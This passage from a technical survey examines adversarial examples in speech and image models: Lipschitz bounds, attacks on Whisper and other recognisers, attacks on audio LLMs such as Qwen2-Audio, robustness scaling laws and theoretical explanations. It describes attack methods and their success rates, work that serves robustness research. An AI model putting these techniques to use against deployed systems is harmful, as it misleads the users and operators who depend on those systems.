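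NaturalSpeech 2 uses a diffusion model to generate continuous vectors instead of discrete entries, and a decoder turns those vectors into sound. SLD-L2S takes a similar approach to produce speech from video of a speaker's lips. These designs remove the jumps that come from choosing discrete entries, but they don't guarantee a small Lipschitz constant.

The Lipschitz constant could be large for speech because a small change in pitch can move the waveform far. Suppose one latent number controls the pitch of a one-second tone near 200 Hz, and a step of 1 changes the pitch by 20 Hz. A step of 0.05 then changes the pitch by 1 Hz and moves the waveform by 1.4 times its norm, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 28 times the norm. With a constant this large, the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues would guarantee a change of label only within a distance larger than any plausible attack. The constant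 could be far smaller under a distance measure that better matches hearing.

The search found no published Lipschitz constant for a speech generator. The closest measurement is in *PoDAR* (Luebs, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which added random noise to the latent vectors of four codecs without discrete lists, decoded them, and measured how much the spectrum differed from the original's. The test used 40 ten-second segments of speech, and some codecs tolerated noise much better than others. But adding random noise measures the average amount of stretching, not the maximum used in the theorem. The test also covered only the decoder, not the network that generates latent vectors.

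Even without added noise, the codecs' reconstructions differed noticeably from the originals. This also makes it harder to transfer an attack from latent vectors to real recordings, because the proof adds the reconstruction error to the size of the attack.

Designers can enforce some smoothness. *LipsAM* (2026) constructs networks for restoring damaged audio with a proven limit on their Lipschitz constants, and a numerical search for the most a network could amplify a change in its input gave results consistent with those limits. *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens* (2024) trains codecs to represent a sound nearly the same way after its spectrum is slightly changed. This makes the encoder more stable, but the theorem's requirement is on the decoder, which must turn nearby latent vectors into nearby sounds.

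### Attacks on speech recognisers

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, an early neural speech recogniser. They chose ten false transcripts for each of 100 recordings, and their attack made DeepSpeech output every one exactly. The added noise peaked on average 31 dB below the recording's peak. This figure compares peaks instead of norms, so it isn't directly comparable to the 39 dB of the Gaussian example. Longer recordings seemed easier to attack, as the Gaussian model predicts, but the effect was not statistically certain.

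In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) used the ratio of norms when they attacked Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech. The table gives word error rates for 75 recordings. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 100%.

| Whisper model | No noise | Random noise, 0 dB | Attack, 40 dB | Attack, 35 dB |
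|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
| Large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

The attack at 40 dB has a hundredth of the norm of the random noise but does slightly more damage to every model. The models that are more robust to noise are also more robust to the attack, which resembles the link that Ford and colleagues found for images. The link does not hold for a SpeechBrain model trained on far less data. Its error rate in the same noise was 89.1%, much worse than the small Whisper model's, but the two were almost equally vulnerable to the attack.

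The attack is about as quiet as the change in the Gaussian example, but this similarity is not evidence that speech is concentrated. The Gaussian figure changes by 10 dB if the recording is ten times longer or shorter, and an attack can succeed simply because a recogniser makes more errors near ordinary speech than necessary.

Whisper's language detector is closer to the setting of the theorems, because it is an ordinary classifier. Olivier and Raj fooled it with noise whose norm was 0.6% of the recording's, a signal-to-noise ratio of 45 dB. Fooling the detector alone raised the medium model's word error rate above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian.

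Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan attacked two speech recognisers on 1,000 recordings, changing each amplitude reading by at most 0.1% of the recording's peak. The word error rate of Whisper's base model rose from 5.2% to 38.5%, while that of wav2vec 2.0 rose from 3.9% to 10.1%. Random noise of the same maximum size had practically no effect on either. The attack may work less well against wav2vec 2.0, but the distribution of speech wouldn't explain such a large difference. If it were the main cause of these failures, recognisers with similar error rates should be about equally vulnerable.

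Keeping a recogniser private offers little protection if it began as a public model. In *TransferBreaker*, the attacker computed the noise on the public model and used it against versions fine-tuned on Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. At 27 dB, the average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. Adversarial training reduced this to 42.8%, and a defence aimed at noise computed on the public model reduced it to 27.8%. An attacker who knew about this defence and trained a similar model could still cause error rates of about 37% to 49% in the Polish and Portuguese tests.

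In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing in-distribution perturbations of speech. They used one network to turn a recording into features that describe its sounds, changed those features by at most 10% of their norm, and turned them back into a waveform with a second network, a vocoder. The changed features may not match those of any real utterance, but the new waveform still sounds like speech.

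The attack raised the word error rate of Whisper's small model from 4.75% to 75.4%. Reconstructing the speech without attacking it gave an error rate of 6.6%, so the vocoder caused little of the increase. Ten volunteers who transcribed the altered recordings had an error rate of only 5.47%, so the attack had not changed the words people heard. Kindermans and Staats's latent attack on drawn curves, by contrast, worked mainly on ambiguous cases.

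Adversarial training reduced the same recogniser's error rate under a standard attack on the waveform from 61% to between 8% and 10%. Under the attack on features, the error rates remained between 67% and 71%. The training had removed many errors that were close to the recordings by one measure of distance but left others that were close by another. Measuring concentration in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance would therefore cover only part of the problem.

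Similar attacks work on models that answer questions about sound. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) describes an attack on Qwen2-Audio that pushes the model's internal representation of a recording as far as possible from the original one. The attack uses only the part of the model that processes sound, which makes the noise much faster to compute. In *SoundBreak* (2026), changing only the soundtrack reduced a model's accuracy on a set of questions about videos from 95.6% to 3.9%. That model takes sound, video and text as input.

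Randomised smoothing offers some protection. Olivier and Raj added Gaussian noise to recordings before giving them to Whisper's base model. Under the attack at 40 dB, the word error rate fell from 80.4% to 21.4%, but without an attack it rose from 3.4% to 9.6%. These results cover only one attack, so they don't guarantee robustness. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee requires the model to give the same answer for more than half of the noisy copies, and whole transcripts seldom match word for word.

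Passing recordings through a codec seemed to work even better, but it mostly hid the recogniser's errors from the attacker without removing them. In tests by Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, the best codec reduced Whisper's error rate from 38.5% to 8.9% when the attacker didn't account for the codec. A standard attack that did account for it also made little progress, because it ignored the jumps between list entries, which make a codec violate the smoothness assumption. When the researchers replaced the jumps with a smooth approximation while computing the attack, error rates rose substantially.

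## Why are image classifiers still vulnerable?

The measurements on CIFAR-10 do not rule out a classifier that labels 95% of ordinary pictures correctly and about 94% under ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. No trained network comes close to that accuracy under attack. *VanillaBench* reports that the best entry on the public leaderboard RobustBench labels 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly, but only 75.28% when they are attacked at this size with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

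That network mislabels 6.4% of ordinary pictures, and the attack raises its error rate by 18.3 percentage points. The half-space that Prescott, Zhang and Evans found grew by only about one point under the same attack, so concentration can account for little more than one of the 18 points. The 94% ceiling assumes an error rate of 5%, so it doesn't apply to all classifiers. The best ordinary networks label 99.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and a robust classifier with so few errors could in principle do much better than 94%.

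The leading entry uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a method applied after training that removes small variations in a network's internal features. This could merely hide errors from gradient attacks, so the paper also introduces an attack that avoids disturbing the affected features. On a smaller network, this attack did more damage than a standard one, but the method still clearly improved robustness.

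### Would larger networks and more data be enough?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness grows with scale. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures from generators of varying quality. To the results they fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

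loss = A/pᵃ + B/Nᵇ + E,

where p is the number of parameters, N is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. In their main version, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic pictures.

Researchers used the formula to choose better training settings. With the same amount of computing, a network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million. Their largest run used 500 million training samples and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost three points above the previous record. The MeanSparse entry, which has the same architecture, scored only 1.6 points higher.

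Even with perfect synthetic images, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation in the study's largest run, so the plateau is a very long extrapolation. The formula also describes only one family of networks and one training method, and a better method could level off at a different accuracy.

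### Do small changes fool people too?

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacked pictures no longer match their labels. Three members of the team correctly labelled, on average, about 64% of the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network had misclassified. If people also labelled all the other attacked pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

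This agreement may be partly a coincidence. The three people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same pictures before the attack, so about 300 or more of their roughly 950 errors probably came from the pictures being small and blurry. On the other hand, the attack was aimed at the network, and one aimed at human vision might fool people more often, but nobody can compute the gradients needed to design one.

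Bartoldson and colleagues used the answers of the three people and GPT-4 to class 727 of the pictures as invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, often because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. RobustBench counts these cases as errors because it uses the corrupted-instance definition. Under the error-region definition, the network would be right if the picture's true class had changed. The three definitions of an adversarial example are therefore not quite equivalent at 8/255.

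Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy to 79.5% and estimated human accuracy to 96.5%. Invalid pictures therefore explain only part of the network's failures, and the gap between the network and people remains about 17 points.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar cases, in which successful attacks of size 8/255 changed what people saw. The note presents this as an observation, not a controlled experiment. Changes of 8/255 can also be visible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used this size as its example of a highly perturbed picture in a study where 330 people tried to spot attacked images.

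Experiments on larger photographs give mixed results. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that subtle changes designed to mislead networks also influence people. But influencing a choice is a much weaker effect than making someone see an elephant as a clock. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, Elsayed and colleagues fooled people with attacks on ordinary networks only when viewing time was short. Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily, sometimes even when people have extra time.

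*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* gives reason for caution about agreement between people and networks on adversarial images. In its experiments, people seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features, such as colour, and from the limited choice of answers. When the experiments controlled for these factors, agreement dropped to near chance.

People can also recognize objects despite some large changes to an image. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), geometric masks laid over photographs were among the most effective attacks on some networks, but six people still named the object correctly more than 93% of the time at every difficulty level.

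Robust training does not by itself give a network human-like categories. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched the latent space of BigGAN for images that two robust ImageNet networks confidently label differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such images. The four networks in the study matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time.

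These figures are less striking than they look because the average over all four networks was bound to be 50%. For every image, one of the two networks had to agree with the person and the other had to disagree. Results from 17 other robust networks on the same images are a better test. Those networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images came from a generator and did not always look natural, so the result doesn't give an error rate for photographs.

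### Do attacks get easier with more pixels?

If high dimension causes adversarial examples, networks should become easier to fool as resolution rises. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this with 192 networks. They used their three image collections (seeds, food and generated pictures) at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. For each collection and size, they trained four architectures in four ways: normally, adversarially, with compressed inputs, and with denoised inputs.

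Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked each network with gradient steps and recorded the smallest change that made it mislabel each picture it had labelled correctly. They reported the mean squared error (MSE) within which 90% of those pictures could be misclassified. One of the networks was CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with text, with a small classifier on top. For the normally trained version, the MSE on the seed pictures fell from 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ at the smallest picture size to 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ at the largest. They concluded that adversarial examples become easier to construct as dimension grows.

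Mean squared error (MSE) is the squared ℓ2 distance divided by the number of colour values, which rises from 12,288 to 480,000. Multiplying the MSE by this number and taking the square root gives the total ℓ2 change.

| Pictures and network | MSE, 64×64 | MSE, 400×400 | ℓ2, 64×64 | ℓ2, 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, CLIP | 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Seeds, ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 2.42 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 | 4.6 |
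| Food, ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Generated, EfficientNet | 6.36 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.58 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Generated, MobileNet, adversarially trained | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.08 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.93 | 0.32 |

The total change grows in 40 of the 48 combinations of collection, architecture and training method. It stays the same in one and shrinks in seven, all of them MobileNet or ResNet-50 networks whose task was to identify which generator made a picture. That task may depend on faint traces in the picture's fine detail.

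In most cases, the nearest error gets farther away in ℓ2 distance, but more slowly than the pictures spread out. If the extra pixels just repeated the old ones, the ℓ2 distance would grow 6.25-fold and the MSE would stay the same. For a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction, the isoperimetric bound on the distance would stay the same and the corresponding MSE would fall 39-fold. For CLIP on seeds, which is between these two cases, the distance doubles and the MSE falls tenfold. Attacks become easier relative to the size of a picture and probably harder to see, but the results are not evidence that errors move closer in absolute distance.

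The CLIP result is also a poor test of dimension, because CLIP resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels and so its input has the same dimension at every resolution. Despite this, the MSE still halves between 256 and 400 pixels a side. If the resizing ignores some of the original pixels, an attacker can leave them unchanged, which lowers the MSE.

At the largest size, CLIP's MSE corresponds to a typical change of a tenth of a brightness level in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so saving the picture would erase a change spread evenly across it. A change of the same ℓ2 size would survive only if it consisted of one-level shifts in about 1% of the colour values.

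Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also compared attacks that force a particular wrong label with attacks that allow any wrong label. For the most robust networks on seeds, forcing a particular label took 3.8 times the MSE at 64 pixels a side and 2.25 times at 400. The ratio also fell for food, from 3.6 to 2.6, but rose for generated pictures, from 3.5 to 3.9.

The cube theorem also extends to attacks that aim for a particular label. If each label covers at least a share V₀ of the cube, expanding any label's region by √(ln(1/V₀)/π) makes it fill about half the cube. For 15 equal regions this distance is only 0.93, whatever the dimension, and the usual argument then applies. But real classes are localised, so the extended theorem is as uninformative about them as the original.

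### Are there too few examples?

Schmidt and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robust learning can require many more examples than ordinary learning, even with two Gaussian classes, centred at θ and −θ. One example can be enough to classify new inputs accurately, but to resist ℓ∞ changes of size ε in n-dimensional inputs, any learning method needs a number of examples that grows at least like ε²√n, up to a logarithmic factor.

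For instance, let n = 3,072, let every entry of θ be 1 or −1, and let the noise in each coordinate have a standard deviation of 4.5. A learner who sees one example from the first class can label a new input by the sign of its inner product with that example. This rule has an error rate of about 0.5%, which rises to about 42% if an attacker can shift every coordinate by 0.25.

The single example contains a lot of noise, which mostly cancels out in the inner product with a random input, but an attacker can choose the sign of every shift so that nothing cancels. Averaging five examples reduces the noise enough to lower the error rate under attack to about 0.2%. Robustness therefore requires a modest amount of extra data in this case, and that amount grows with the dimension.

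Ordinary networks fail even on pictures they were trained on, which a shortage of examples doesn't explain. In the two-class CIFAR-10 tests by Sutton and colleagues, attacks succeeded on 92% of training pictures, slightly more often than on test pictures. A shortage could better explain why adversarial training works less well on new pictures than on the ones used in training. But Bartoldson and colleagues used 10,000 times as many training samples as CIFAR-10 has training pictures, and their network still failed on a quarter of attacked pictures. A shortage could still be part of the cause, because the image generators that produced the extra samples had learned from CIFAR-10 and may have added little new information.

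In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) separated the error due to limited data from the error due to the attack. They compared a classifier's error rate under attack with the lowest possible error rate without one. The difference is within a factor of two of the classifier's excess error without an attack plus the probability that an input lies within the attack distance of a point the classifier labels differently.

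They then calculated how small this difference can be in the worst case. Suppose that the probability of each label changes at a limited rate across the input space, and that the share of ambiguous inputs shrinks in proportion as one demands closer ties between the labels. For N samples and ℓ2 attacks of size ε, the best achievable difference is of order

N^(−2/(n+2)) + ε.

More data reduces only the first term. The second remains even for a learner who knows the distribution exactly.

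With n = 3,072, halving the first term would take 2¹⁵³⁷ times as many samples. Real learners don't face this worst case, since ordinary networks learn CIFAR-10 from 50,000 pictures. The calculation assumes that the inputs cover the whole cube, with a density bounded above and below, but photographs occupy a tiny part of it.

### Is the robust classifier too hard to compute?

There may be enough data to identify a robust classifier but no practical way to find it. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) proves that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited computing time can find one from relatively few examples. It also constructs a task in which a simple linear rule classifies ordinary inputs well and a robust classifier exists, but a large class of efficient algorithms can't find the robust one.

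The construction puts the robust information in a single direction of a high-dimensional space. The two classes form separate layers along this direction, but they look like the same Gaussian along almost any other. The space has exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, and testing one reveals almost nothing about the others. The linear rule that is easy to learn uses a different feature, which a small change to the input can reverse.

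The proof covers statistical-query algorithms, which learn only from approximate averages over the data. Many common methods, including versions of gradient descent, work this way. However, the limit might not apply to an algorithm that uses individual examples in some way other than averaging.

Nobody has shown that the robust features of photographs are computationally hard to learn. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations for CIFAR-10 is a projection for one known method, so it isn't evidence of such hardness. A hardness theorem would have to rule out every efficient method. People recognise objects robustly, so a solution exists, but that doesn't tell us how much computation a network would need to learn one.

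### Does the weakness come from the networks?

Some theorists treat the network as random instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* considers one fixed input and a network whose first-layer weights are random. The input can be any photograph, so the result doesn't depend on whether the distribution of photographs is concentrated.

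The input has k channels at each position, such as the colour values of a pixel. The proof applies the same k-dimensional rotation to every position and considers all the inputs that result. For a suitable network and an even k, reversing the sign of an input reverses the sign of the output. At least half of the rotated inputs therefore have an output of zero or more, and at least half have an output of zero or less.

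An isoperimetric inequality for rotations then implies that almost every rotated version of the input is close to another for which the network gives the opposite answer. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first-layer weights, and rotated random weights are just as likely as the original ones. The original input is therefore as likely to be vulnerable as a randomly rotated one.

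With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²/32), the output is zero or an input with a different answer lies within

τ/√(k − 2) times the spectral norm of the input,

where the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the input, written as a matrix with one column per position, can stretch a vector. A probability of 99% requires τ = 13. If the first layer is fully connected, the whole picture counts as one position. The distance is then 23% of the picture's norm for 3,072 colour values and 3.4% for 150,528.

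The result is much weaker for standard convolutional networks, which treat each pixel as a position. A colour pixel has three channels, which is an odd number, and with four the guaranteed distance would still be several times the picture's norm. A version for the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, requires the number of channels to grow faster than the logarithm of the input size.

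*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* gives a shorter distance, of order ‖x‖/√n for an input x with n values, and shows how to find the adversarial example. With probability at least 95%, a single gradient step is enough. The proof combines three facts about a random network:

- The size of its output is at most some constant a.
- The slope at x is at least some constant C.
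- Within a distance of 2a/C, the slope changes by at most C/3.

The slope therefore stays at or above 2C/3, so moving downhill by 2a/C lowers the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign.

The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, a smooth activation and a channel count that does not grow too much from one layer to the next. Ordinary image networks may not meet the last condition, because their first layer usually expands three colour channels into dozens.

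More importantly, people use trained networks, not random ones, but some of the randomness can survive training. In a fully connected first layer, each gradient step adds only a combination of training inputs to the weights. If all the inputs lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, the components of the weights perpendicular to it keep their random initial values, unless the training method deliberately shrinks them. The network's output can then still change sharply in directions in which the data never vary. Melamed and colleagues proved that trained two-layer networks can have adversarial examples for this reason.

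This account fits photographs better than the concentration theorems do, because it assumes that the data occupy a small part of the input space. But photographs do not lie exactly in a flat subspace. The mechanism also can't be the whole explanation. Adversarial training changes the network in the directions that attacks use, yet the best adversarially trained network still misclassifies a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures.

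In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from pictures of random noise and changed them until a trained network was at least 90% confident that they belonged to a given class. They then measured how many directions the resulting pictures varied in, using the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components.

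An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while the real photographs in a class had a ratio of about 10. The most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250. Across 18 networks, those with lower ratios were more robust, and the starting noise had to move farther to reach a class in those networks. In the most robust networks, a few of the classes with the lowest ratios produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer instead of noise.

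Salvatore and colleagues concluded that networks assign far too much of the input space to each class, so every picture is close to every class. But the high ratio they measured is partly a result of the weakness it is meant to explain. If a tiny change is enough to make a network confidently assign random noise to a class, the changed images are still almost pure noise, and noise varies in nearly every direction. The ratio would therefore be high whatever the reason such a small change is enough.

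Their geometric model also does not explain the actual distances. It represents a class as an ellipsoid in the cube and predicts that the squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is an ℓ2 distance of about 7, which is four times the largest ℓ2 change that an attack of 8/255 can make.
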